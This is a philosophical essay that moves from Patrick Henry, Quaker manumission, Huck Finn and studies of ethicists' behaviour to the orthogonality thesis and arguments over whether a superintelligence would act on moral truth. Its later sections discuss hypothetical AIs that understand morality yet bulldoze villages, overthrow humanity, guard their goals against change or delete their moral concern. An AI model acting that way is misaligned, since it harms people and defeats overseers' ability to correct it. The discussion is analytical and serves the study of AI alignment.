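In January 1773 Henry wrote to thank the Quaker Robert Pleasants for Anthony Benezet's book against the slave trade. In the letter, *Patrick Henry to Robert Pleasants* (University of Chicago Press), he is amazed that slavery flourishes in a country so fond of liberty. He thinks every honest person who considers slavery rejects it in theory, but that few reject it in practice out of conscience. He admits that he has bought slaves and says living without them would be inconvenient, but writes, "I will not, I cannot justify it."

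Copies of the letter differ slightly. The Chicago text comes from a 1957 biography. In the version that the abolitionist newspaper The Liberator ran in 1853, available in The Liberator Files' *Opinions of Constitutional Fathers*, Henry mentions the inconvenience of living "here" without slaves, which sounds slightly more like a plea about conditions in Virginia. Haverford College's copy begins "Dear Sr.", and SNAC's *Letter, 1773 January 18, Hanover*, an archive record, supplies Pleasants's name in brackets. But the contents fit Pleasants well, and the admission is the same in the Chicago and Liberator versions.

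Henry had a better excuse than inconvenience, though he doesn't mention it. Before 1782 a Virginian needed official approval to free a slave, and according to Our American Revolution's *The Business of Freeing a Slave in Virginia*, fewer than 25 people gained their freedom that way between 1723 and the Revolution. Henry predicts that a chance to abolish slavery will come. Until then, he thinks owners should treat their slaves gently and pass on pity for them and an abhorrence of slavery to the descendants who inherit the slaves.

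Pleasants did much more, although he also had a lot to lose. His family owned more than 220 slaves in 1771. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Robert Pleasants (1723–1801)*, he encouraged his father and half-brother to write wills that would free their slaves as soon as the law allowed. During the Revolutionary War he illegally freed some of his father's slaves and settled them on 350 acres of his own land, and local authorities fined him. In November 1782, six months after the law changed, he recorded a deed that freed 78 people. Several relatives refused to carry out the wills, so he sued them, and in 1799 Virginia's Court of Appeals ruled that the slaves were entitled to freedom. At least 400 people benefited, though some had to keep working for their masters until they were thirty.

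### Whether such admissions changed the law

The 1782 law let owners free their slaves without asking the legislature. There is little evidence that Henry's letter contributed to it. Pleasants and other Quakers petitioned for the change in 1780, and Monticello's *Robert Pleasants* credits their petitioning with success. Henry's grandson William Wirt Henry writes in *Patrick Henry* (1891) that Henry undoubtedly supported the bill and may have introduced it. But he admired Henry, and he reports that the journal of that session is lost, so this is a guess.

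Admissions like Henry's may still have helped indirectly, because leaders who were embarrassed about slavery had little reason to stop Quakers from giving it up. The law required nothing of other owners, so legislators who thought slavery wrong but wanted to keep their slaves could easily vote for it. Even so, over 1,200 Virginians asked for its repeal, according to SHEC's teaching document *Virginians Petition to Prevent the Emancipation of Slaves*. The law was also hard on the people it freed. Under *The Virginia Manumission Act, 1782*, a justice of the peace could jail a freed person for leaving the county without a copy of the emancipation papers.

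The historian Eva Sheppard Wolf estimates that owners freed about 10,000 people under the law, fewer than other historians have thought. Virginia had almost 300,000 enslaved people in 1790. According to Gellman's (2007) review of Wolf's book, she sampled manumission documents from eight counties and found that principle motivated most owners only in the first decade. After the mid-1790s, owners more often freed individuals as a reward or to secure loyalty, which could strengthen slavery by giving those still enslaved a reason to obey.

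Henry lived for seventeen years after the law removed his best excuse. In 1788 he opposed the proposed United States Constitution and, as Milestone Documents' *Patrick Henry* explains, tried to win over slaveholders by warning that a federal government might free their slaves. According to the published debates, he said that he deplored slavery but that prudence forbade its abolition, the kind of justification he had refused to give in 1773. When Pleasants founded an abolition society in 1790 and invited him to join, Henry declined.

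In his will of November 1798, Henry left his wife twenty slaves of her choice and divided most of the others among their children. Three months later he added that she could free "one or two". So he did hand down his slaves, as he had expected to in 1773, but he wrote nothing in the will about pity or abhorrence. The only other inheritance he mentions is the Christian religion.

### Moved too little

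Henry regretted his conduct, admired people who behaved better, and wanted to be more like them, so he was not unmoved. He may also have wanted to look good to a Quaker he respected, but a polite note about the book would have been enough for that. His conscience probably motivated him somewhat, though less than convenience did. Most judgment internalists can easily accept this, since they require only that a moral judgment come with some motivation, even if it is weak.

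Whether someone has a weak moral motive or none at all matters for a forecast, even though the difference would have meant nothing to the people Henry owned. Suppose a planter would give up £20 a year to stop owning slaves, but hiring workers instead would cost him £200 a year more, so he keeps his slaves. If better tools later cut the extra cost to £15, he frees them, while a planter with no moral motive keeps his to save the £15. The mild moral preferences that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss could matter in the same way in a very rich civilization.

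Some Virginians hoped for something like this. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Abolition in Post-Revolution Virginia*, tobacco growing had declined in parts of the state, which led people to expect slavery to matter less. Several writers published plans to end slavery gradually. The most thorough, by the law professor St. George Tucker in 1796, would by his own estimate have taken about a century, and the House of Delegates tabled it. Money wasn't the only obstacle, since many white Virginians feared living among large numbers of free Black people, and cheaper labor would not have changed that.

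### Huck and Jim

Huckleberry Finn has run away from his violent father and is traveling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach free territory, Jim talks about buying his wife and, if necessary, getting an abolitionist to steal their children. Huck is horrified to be helping take away what he sees as the property of Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had. When two men with guns ask whether the man on the raft is white or Black, Huck says he is white and lets them think he has smallpox. Later Huck writes a letter telling Miss Watson where Jim is, but he remembers his time with Jim, tears up the letter, and decides that he will go to hell.

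In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that Huck has the bad morality of the slaveholding society that raised him, and that his sympathy for Jim overcomes it. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in, but none for helping him. It never occurs to him that his moral principles might be wrong. Afterward he concludes only that morality is too much trouble and that he will do whatever is handiest.

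Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his officers that killing Jews was a hard duty and praised them for carrying it out without losing their decency. Bennett takes Himmler to have felt some sympathy for his victims and to have overruled it on principle. Both Huck and Himmler were mistaken about morality, but Himmler's mistake did far more harm because he lived up to his beliefs. Bennett recommends checking one's principles against one's sympathies, though he thinks sympathy can also be wrong.

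In "Moral Worth" (2002), Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit, because she thinks a person can act for the reasons that make an act right without believing that it is right. During their weeks on the raft, Huck watches Jim hope, worry and miss his children, and comes to see him as a person much like himself. When he has the chance to betray Jim, he can't do it. On Arpaly's interpretation, Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes it right to help him, even though Huck would call his response weakness.

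Twain gives some evidence for each interpretation. Huck's change of heart seems to be more than a passing feeling, since he risks what he believes is damnation. But if he has learned something about Jim, he has not applied it to other slaves. Later in the book he makes up a story about a steamboat accident in which a Black man dies, and says that nobody was hurt. When Tom Sawyer offers to help free Jim, Huck is shocked that a respectable boy would do such a thing.

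Huck's case is also compatible with internalism, because his judgment that he ought to report Jim moves him enough to get into the canoe. His case shows that people can do the right thing without knowing that it is right, so a good future may not require anyone to discover the moral truth.

### Four combinations

Henry, Huck and two others fill a table that sorts people by whether they know what is right and whether they are moved to do it. "Moved" here means moved strongly enough to do what is in fact right, whatever the person calls it.

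| | Moved enough to do right | Moved too little, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what is right | Robert Pleasants | Patrick Henry |
| Does not know | Huckleberry Finn | A planter who sees nothing wrong with slavery |

The moral scientists of Amorality belong in the same cell as Henry, and they fit it better than he does, because their knowledge doesn't move them at all. An unmoved civilization always belongs in that cell, but an ignorant one could belong in either cell in the bottom row. So we can't say whether an unmoved civilization is better than an ignorant one without knowing what moves the ignorant one.

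If only outcomes count, Pleasants ranks first. Huck ranks second because he helps one man, while Pleasants, who also had land and lawyers, used what he knew to help hundreds of people, most of whom were not his friends. Henry and the planter tie for last if they treat their slaves the same way, but Henry recommended treating slaves gently, so he might rank slightly higher.

### Knowledge as good in itself

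W. D. Ross thought knowledge is good whether or not anyone uses it. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he imagines two universes with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed in the same way, but the people in one understand nature and its laws far better. He thinks that universe is better. Ross also thought knowing general principles is worth more than knowing isolated facts, so moral knowledge should count for a good deal. On this view, Henry's case would be better than the planter's even if their slaves lived exactly the same lives.

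Ross's ranking of goods probably wouldn't put Henry ahead of Huck, because it places virtue above knowledge. Ross thought the best motive was the desire to do one's duty, but he also counted the desire to spare someone else pain as morally good, and Huck has that desire.

The two universes differ only in understanding, so comparing them doesn't show how much understanding is worth relative to other things. If it is worth only a little, it could break a tie between two slave societies but could not make up for many people's suffering. The example is also about knowledge of the laws of nature, and moral knowledge may be different. If a jailer starves his prisoners and understands perfectly why this is wrong, many people would say that his understanding makes the situation worse. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so someone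 could agree with Ross that knowledge is good by itself and still deny that the jailer's knowledge makes the situation better.

### Ignorance and blame

People who think the jailer's understanding makes things worse may be thinking about blame. The usual view is that someone who knowingly does wrong deserves more blame than someone who doesn't know any better. Gideon Rosen, in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), and Michael Zimmerman, in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), defend a strong version of this view. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

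1. Someone who does wrong because she doesn't know it is wrong deserves blame for it only if she deserves blame for her ignorance.
2. She deserves blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something else she did wrong and deserves blame for, such as refusing to listen to a critic.
3. If she didn't know that this was wrong either, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on.
4. So she deserves blame only if, at some point, she did something wrong and knew that it was wrong.

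Rosen's example is a slaveholder in the ancient Hittite empire, where Rosen supposes nobody questioned slavery. This man does terrible wrong, but if he never knowingly neglected to think about it, Rosen believes we shouldn't blame him. Rosen also thinks it is usually hard to tell whether anyone has knowingly done wrong, because people often persuade themselves at the last moment that what they are doing is fine. Henry is one of the clearer cases, since he put his admission in writing, but we can't know from one 1773 letter what he was thinking each time he bought someone.

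Elizabeth Harman rejects the second premise in "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011). In her view, a person can deserve blame for a false moral belief even if she never mismanaged her thinking, because the belief itself can show that the person doesn't care enough about what matters. The planter hears a mother scream when he sells her son, and he concludes that the sale is ordinary business. Someone who cared properly about her would not have found that easy to believe.

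If Harman is right, the planter's ignorance is no excuse. He might even deserve more blame than Henry, who at least felt sorry for his slaves. Rosen could reply that the planter learned to ignore such screams as a small child, and that we can't fault him for his upbringing. But this reply might also excuse Henry, because his upbringing may have made his conscience weak. It seems harsh to blame everyone in a society for missing something that none of their neighbors noticed, but it may be worse to say that only the few owners who had doubts were to blame for centuries of slavery.

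The table below ranks the four cells on each view, with 1 as the best. In the last two columns, 1 goes to whoever deserves the least blame.

| | Only outcomes count | Knowledge is also good in itself | Ignorance usually excuses (Rosen, Zimmerman) | Ignorance does not excuse (Harman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasants | 1 | 1 | tied for 1 | tied for 1 |
| Huck | 2 | 2 | tied for 1 | tied for 1 |
| Henry | tied for 3 | 3 | 4 | about tied for 3 |
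| The planter | tied for 3 | 4 | 3, or tied for 1 if he has a full excuse | about tied for 3 |

Pleasants and Huck rank above Henry and the planter on almost every view, so motivation seems to matter more than knowledge. The views differ mainly on how Henry and the planter rank against each other. The columns on blame also measure something different from the first column, since a future in which everyone has an excuse can still be terrible for enslaved people.

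### Better, equal or worse

To compare whole civilizations, suppose that three countries each have a million enslaved people, and that this number changes only when people go free. People in the first country know slavery is wrong but aren't moved to end it. Each generation has a 10 percent chance of becoming much more compassionate, perhaps through a religious revival, and since people already know slavery is wrong, they then free everyone. People in the second country don't know slavery is wrong and are indifferent to it. Their chance of a revival is the same, but only half of revivals there lead people to notice the slaves, so the chance of freeing them is 5 percent per generation. People in the third country are like Huck. They think it is wrong to help slaves escape, but each generation helps a fifth of those still enslaved to do so.

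After ten generations, the first country would have about 349,000 people in slavery on average, the second about 599,000 and the third about 107,000. So the first country, the unmoved one, does better than one kind of ignorant country and worse than another. If there is no chance of a revival, the first two countries are equally bad forever. If Huck's countrymen help only one slave in twenty per generation, the third country has about 599,000 people in slavery after ten generations, more than the unmoved country.

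In a fourth kind of country, people have false moral beliefs and are strongly moved by them, as Himmler was. This country would probably be the worst, and its people might invade the others out of a sense of duty.

Virginia was not purely any of these, but its history suggests that a revival can be short. The Revolution encouraged people to apply talk of liberty to slavery, and for about ten years most owners who freed slaves did so on principle. In 1831 and 1832, after Nat Turner's rebellion, the legislature debated gradual emancipation but dropped it, and slavery in the state ended because of the Civil War. Gellman observes that even the critics of slavery in the legislative debate argued mostly about economics. If that is typical, moral knowledge doesn't simply remain available until people care enough to act on it.

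### Ethics professors and meat

If learning moral truths tended to make people better, ethics professors should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in several studies. In one, published in 2014, they surveyed several hundred American ethicists, other philosophers, and professors in other fields about things like voting, calling their mothers, donating blood and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues, but they did not clearly behave better than both of the other groups on any of them.

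The results on meat were the most striking. Sixty percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other philosophers and 45 percent of professors in other fields. So ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at that meal. These percentages don't show how many of those who condemned eating meat also ate it, and one dinner is a rough measure of a person's diet.

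Other studies didn't rely on professors' reports about themselves. Schwitzgebel (2009) found that obscure contemporary ethics books, the kind borrowed mostly by professors and advanced students, were about 50 percent more likely to be missing from leading academic libraries than comparable philosophy books on other subjects. This is weak evidence about ethicists in particular, because nobody knows who took the books. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2010) found that ethicists voted about as often as other professors.

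Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat. So the original finding seems fairly robust, but moral knowledge may affect behavior more on some issues than on others. All of these studies also compare people who chose different careers, so ethicists might have behaved worse if they had studied something else.

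Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer ran a better test in 2020 by assigning 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to a unit on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group. Afterward, 43 percent of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 percent to 45 percent. In the other group, it stayed at 52 percent.

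A fall of 7 percentage points is about what we would see if the extra 14 percent of students whom the unit persuaded had all stopped buying meat on campus and nobody else had changed. More likely, a larger number cut back a little. The students may also have wanted to please their teachers, although they had no obvious reason to think of their teachers while buying lunch. The researchers also tried to measure the effect with meal vouchers, but few students used them and the researchers could not detect an effect.

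In a follow-up, the same researchers had 730 students read an argument for vegetarianism and discuss it, and half of them also watched footage of factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent to 54 percent, and the footage made no detectable difference. Students again bought less meat afterward, but all of them had read the argument, so there was no untreated group to compare them with. Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 2020 with a lecture on the effects of meat on health and the climate. Students who heard it became 4.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meal with meat, and the effect lasted three years, according to a later paper. The lecture also appealed to the students' own health, so some may have changed for selfish reasons.

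These experiments are good evidence that moral arguments can change what people do, at least when the change is easy and alternatives are available. They count against the cynical hypothesis, since the students had little to gain by changing what they ate when nobody was watching. But most of the students' purchases that contained meat before would still have contained it after. Schwitzgebel suggests an explanation that could fit both the students and the professors. He thinks people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them, so someone who learns that a common practice is wrong may conclude that everyone is worse than she thought, and go on as before. Students who take a class together can change together, but a professor usually learns her ethics among colleagues who all still eat meat.

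Henry's neighbors owned slaves, and in his letter he called the inconvenience of living without them "general". By contrast, the Quakers' Virginia meeting decided in 1784 to expel members who refused to free their slaves, so a Quaker who freed his was only doing what other Quakers did. Even then, several of Pleasants's relatives left the Quakers and kept their slaves.

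## A superintelligence that knows the moral truth and wants something else

Patrick Henry felt uneasy about owning slaves, and the professors who went on eating meat may have wanted to be about as good as their colleagues. A moral truth can influence people through motives like these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an artificial mind might have none of them, however intelligent it became. An alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury or its offspring. But we can easily imagine a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build than one with human values.

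### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve one's goals. One exception is that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. Another is that an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

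Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers use "rationality" in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would rather have a tooth pulled without anesthetic next Tuesday than prick his finger on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be very good at planning. The sand-counting machine might also fail some demanding standard of rationality and still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom concentrates on intelligence because he wants to predict what such systems would do.

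The thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely.

### If beliefs could motivate by themselves

If the Humeans are right that no belief motivates anyone without a desire, the machine can learn every moral truth and go on counting sand. But Bostrom doesn't think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume. He describes three ways the machine might still bulldoze a fishing village on the beach to count faster, even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves.

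The superintelligence might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It believes that destroying the village is wrong and is somewhat reluctant to do it, but it wants an accurate count more. Or it might never form the moral beliefs that would motivate it. It could model the tides and predict every word of the villagers' protests without ever believing that evicting them would be wrong. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing that works like a belief or a desire, though it still steers the world very effectively toward a final count.

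Only the machine with the overriding desire knows the moral truth and wants something else. This example is a good reply to most judgment internalists, who claim only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh. But it doesn't answer Mackie's example of Plato's Form of the Good, because knowledge of the Form would overrule every contrary desire. Someone who used this reply against Plato would just be denying that any such Form exists, as Mackie did.

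The machine that lacks the right beliefs and the machine that has no beliefs at all could both exist even if Plato were right, since neither knows the Form of the Good. Bostrom argues similarly that even if some moral facts necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, a mind could be flawless at planning and still lack a faculty it needs to comprehend those facts. That is enough to save the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't require the machine to know anything about morality. Mackie's claim that we could know objective values only through a special faculty also supports the thesis, because the more special the faculty, the less reason there is to expect every clever mind to have it.

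A realist who wants to refute the thesis with motivating moral facts therefore needs truths that any sufficiently clever mind will learn, and that no mind can learn without being moved enough to act. Plato's Form would move everyone who knew it, but few minds could ever know it. A mind could discover Brink's facts about flourishing through ordinary research without being moved by them.

### Possible minds and likely minds

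Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014) offers a picture of the universe in which machines like the sand counter hardly matter. He gives each of his six possibilities a label from academic philosophy, though he says the labels are only an attempt:

| Dai's label | What he supposes |
|---|---|
| Realist and internalist | There are facts about what everyone should prefer. Most advanced beings discover them and end up with similar preferences. |
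| Realist and externalist | There are facts about what everyone should value, but they move only part of each mind. |
| Relativist | There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are right and wrong ways to turn one's emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences. |
| Subjectivist | There are no such right and wrong ways, but each person's reflection settles on one set of preferences. |
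| Moral anti-realist | Reflection could take the same person to different places, depending on the order in which she met the arguments, or on whether she had drunk a cup of coffee. |
| Normative anti-realist | There are no facts even about what is rational. |

Only the top two rows can help an optimist who starts from moral realism. The top row is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the paperclip makers that Dai expects to be rare are still possible minds. The optimist can accept everything Bostrom says about possible minds, since she claims only that the future will probably be good. Dai also expects more sophisticated minds to take over the paperclip makers, which assumes that the more sophisticated minds are also stronger.

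Stuart Armstrong defends a stronger version of the thesis, on which high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak version, on which an agent that optimizes for paperclips is possible, from a strong one, on which making an intelligent agent with one goal is no harder than making one with another. Dai's top row fits the weak version easily. It is harder to reconcile with Armstrong's claim, because if most species that cross the galaxy find out what to prefer and come to prefer it, something about advanced minds is pushing them toward the same goals.

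Yudkowsky thinks nothing could push every possible mind in this way. In a reply to Dai that is evidently his, he says we already know enough to reject internalism. He thinks people who believe that some facts would motivate anyone who knew them are mistaking the facts' effect on *us* for a property of the facts. Bostrom quotes a comic example of this kind of mistake. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if any creature would find such women attractive. The comparison explains well why moral facts could seem to have a universal pull even if they don't. A realist can answer that the badness of agony is less like a woman's looks than like the danger of a cliff, which exists for any creature that can fall. But a machine that didn't care about its own survival could know about the danger and still drive off the cliff.

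Shared values among aliens would also not prove that moral facts exist. A commenter on Dai's post observed that evolution could explain the similarity instead. If it does, agreement among a thousand evolved species gives us little reason to expect a machine to agree with them.

### The realist case against the thesis

Some moral realists think that a superintelligence would be moral, or at least that it probably would. The essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* puts the argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

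1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Greater intelligence tends to bring more true beliefs.
3. So greater intelligence tends to bring more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that something is wrong is a very good reason, and a strong motive, not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

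The conclusion is about what is likely, so being able to imagine a brilliant machine that cares only about paperclips doesn't refute it. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made this point in 2023, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. We can also imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false, but we don't expect such a being to exist. He also defends the step from intelligence to moral knowledge. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. He thinks that if it can discover truths like these, which are not part of the natural world, it could discover moral truths too.

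The comparison with mathematics is reasonable, but moral mistakes are harder to detect in practice: an error in an engineer's calculations may bring down her bridge, which would not happen because she was wrong about whom it is permissible to evict. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point in *Can AI do philosophy?*, saying that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, which makes it less clear how AIs would come to know them. This gives some support to the possibility, raised by Bostrom, that a machine never acquires the right beliefs. One commenter on the six-step argument adds that even if intelligence does lead to moral truth in the long run, a machine might become powerful enough to overthrow humanity long before then.

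The step from moral belief to final goals is still the most doubtful. The essay concedes that it fails if a strong form of externalism is true and moral beliefs have no general connection to motivation. Its first defense is that for an ideally rational agent, judging something wrong entails having a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. But by Bostrom's distinction, a superintelligence need not be ideally rational in that sense. The second defense is that for a sufficiently rational agent, believing something wrong produces some motivation against it, though other motives could outweigh it. This is more plausible but too weak to support the next step, since a machine with some motivation to spare the village might still have final goals that require bulldozing it.

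Another argument tries to replace the doubtful step with judgment internalism. According to Dung, the mathematician Olle Häggström observed in 2018 that a superintelligence would have to be moral if objective moral truths exist and are knowable, and internalism is true. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

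Dung's main objection is that internalism would not help even if it were true. Like the moral scientists of Amorality, a machine could say that killing is wrong, be unmoved, and turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist would only deny that the machine had made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting."

Some other arguments that an AI will be moral also depend on a definition. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whatever its designers want. If a genuine moral agent is one that acts on moral reasons, this is nearly true by definition, and the open question is whether a superintelligence would be one. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that an AI would have an ethics of its own only if it could work out which moral principles to follow, intended to act on them, and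 could revise them when it found inconsistencies. Because the intention is a separate condition, his framework allows for a machine that meets only the first, and is excellent at working out moral principles but has no interest in acting on them.

### Whether a clever mind would change its goals

People sometimes change what they want after thinking about it, which is probably the best reason to expect the same of a superintelligence. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. In their view, the usual case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine is supposed to surpass us in general intelligence, which includes questioning one's goals, but the orthogonality thesis is about skill at achieving goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental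 vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the case survives this objection.

Dung accepts that the machine could reconsider its goals, but denies that it would usually have any motive to change them. If he wants his football team to win, losing that desire would be bad for the goal, because he might then join the other side. A sand counter that adopted morality as its goal would count less sand, so by its present standard the change would be a mistake. Bostrom calls this tendency to keep one's present goals "goal-content integrity". He notes some exceptions, including an agent that already wants to become the type of agent that compassion motivates. A mind that wanted to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be, would also change its other goals to fit what it learned. But then the change would come from *de dicto* moral motivation, and the realist would have to explain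 how the machine came to have it.

Humans don't seem to protect their goals so carefully. A gambler may hear a sermon, lose his taste for cards and be glad of it. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. That isn't very convincing, because people seem to want many other things for their own sake, such as their children's happiness. His better suggestion is that human goals may be open to argument because of how human minds developed, and that the goals of a machine with a different history may not be. He points out that programmers can train a system to excel at nearly any scoring rule they choose, including a badly written one that rewards a video game player for moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether this would hold for the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

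Dung says that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. Of the work Dung discusses, Peter Railton's comes closest to showing this. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, moral sensitivity might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. But moral sensitivity can also serve bad goals, as when a confidence trickster notices that a widow is lonely.

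In a 2026 essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog writes that we should *ensure* that the AIs we build consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them, so he doesn't seem to be relying on moral truth alone to motivate them.

### A mind that gives morality 20 percent

If believing that something is wrong brings only some motivation, a superintelligence might be in the second row of Dai's table, with values that are a compromise between morality and its own projects. Dai calls this externalism, while Yudkowsky, in his reply, calls it a weaker kind of internalism. Dai's label is right by the definitions used here, because he says only that *most* intelligent beings would be motivated.

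The value of such a compromise depends on what the two aims require. Suppose a superintelligence controls a thousand star systems and has no other minds to trade with. It scores every possible future out of 100, with up to 80 points for its own project, computing digits of pi, and up to 20 for moral value. Using all thousand systems for computing earns the full 80 points, so each system contributes 0.08 points.

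Suppose first that people live in ten of the systems, and that the moral truth requires only that these people live well, which they will do if the machine leaves them alone. By leaving them alone, the machine gives up 0.8 points of pi but earns all 20 moral points, for a total of 99.2. Taking their systems would give it a total of 80. So it leaves them alone, and the moral requirement is fully met. Even a moral weight of 1 percent would be just enough, because the machine would give up 0.99 points of pi to gain 1 moral point. Here a mild moral preference does a lot of good, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest it might.

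Now suppose that the moral truth favors as many happy lives as possible, so that the 20 points depend on how many of the thousand systems people fill. Each system is worth 0.02 points as a home for people and 0.08 points as a computer. The machine therefore uses every system for computing, including the ten where people already live, even though it gives morality 20 percent of the weight.

This outcome depends on how the machine combines its two aims. If the moral part of its mind controlled a fifth of the territory instead of a fifth of the score, people would get 200 systems. They would also get 200 if each doubling of an aim's territory added the same amount to that aim's score, because the machine would then do best by dividing the stars in proportion to the weights. Dai says that the values would represent compromises but doesn't say how the parts of the mind would reach them, so his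 second possibility covers both a future with 200 inhabited systems and one with none.

The aims can also conflict more directly. Suppose nobody lives in any of the systems, and the fastest computers are made of minds that suffer while they work. Using them everywhere would earn the full 80 points for pi but lose 20 for the suffering, leaving 60. If these computers are 10 percent faster than ordinary ones, ordinary ones earn about 73 points, and the machine uses those. If they are twice as fast, ordinary ones earn only 40, and the machine creates the suffering minds. It does so whenever the painful computers are more than a third faster, so its moral concern prevents cruelty only when the cruelty would gain it little. If the moral truth counted suffering as much worse than happiness is good, the penalty might be 100 points instead of 20, and the machine would never use the painful computers,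 even though it gave morality the same weight.

A moral motive that never affects a decision may not last, either. Bostrom points out that storing and processing part of an agent's goals can take more resources than it is worth if that part is unlikely to ever make a difference, which gives the agent a reason to delete it. In the future where every system is used for computing, the weight the machine gives to morality might change nothing for a million years, and the machine might delete it to free up memory. If it later came across an inhabited planet that it could spare while giving up almost nothing, it would no longer want to.

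## Denmark and France: acting on moral truth and losing the competition

A superintelligence that gives morality a fifth of the weight in its decisions may still use every star for computing, because its other goal outweighs morality. Jim Buhler argues in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* that even a civilization wholly devoted to the moral truth might have little effect on the future, because rivals that care only about expanding would take most of the territory.

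### Seven conditions

For agents to do what is objectively best, Buhler says, all of these conditions must hold:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognize it.
3. The agents find something that they take to be a moral truth.
4. They accept it unconditionally, however counterintuitive it is.
5. What they found really is the moral truth.
6. They succeed in acting on it, without practical mistakes.
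7. They stick to it forever, and their values never drift.

He thinks all seven are unlikely to hold together. He has some sympathy for the first, since he finds it plausible that some experiences are good or bad in themselves, but he doubts that any moral truths are unconnected with sentience. On the second, he sees no reason to assume that anyone could find the moral truth with enough certainty, especially if it is more complicated than "pleasure is good and suffering is bad". On the third and fourth, he points out that agents who dislike what they find may not act on it, and cites Tomasik's remark about the book of moral truth. He also expects competition within a civilization to favor values that help people survive, reproduce and expand, and sees no reason to think the moral truth is especially good for that.

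Buhler gives no probabilities. If the seven conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all seven would hold about 21 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, they would all hold about 48 percent of the time, and even odds would require about 91 percent each.

These figures depend partly on how finely one divides the argument. The argument for optimism had a single premise that civilizations will discover the moral truth, but this premise covers Buhler's second, third and fifth conditions. Someone who gives the premise 80 percent should give each of the three conditions about 93 percent, so that they multiply to about 80 percent.

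The conditions are also not independent. Nobody can find a moral truth that doesn't exist, so the first condition affects several others. A civilization careful enough to avoid moral mistakes would probably avoid many practical ones too, and might guard its values against drift. If the last five conditions always held or failed together, with an 80 percent chance of holding, and the first two still had an 80 percent chance each, the chance that all seven hold would be about 51 percent.

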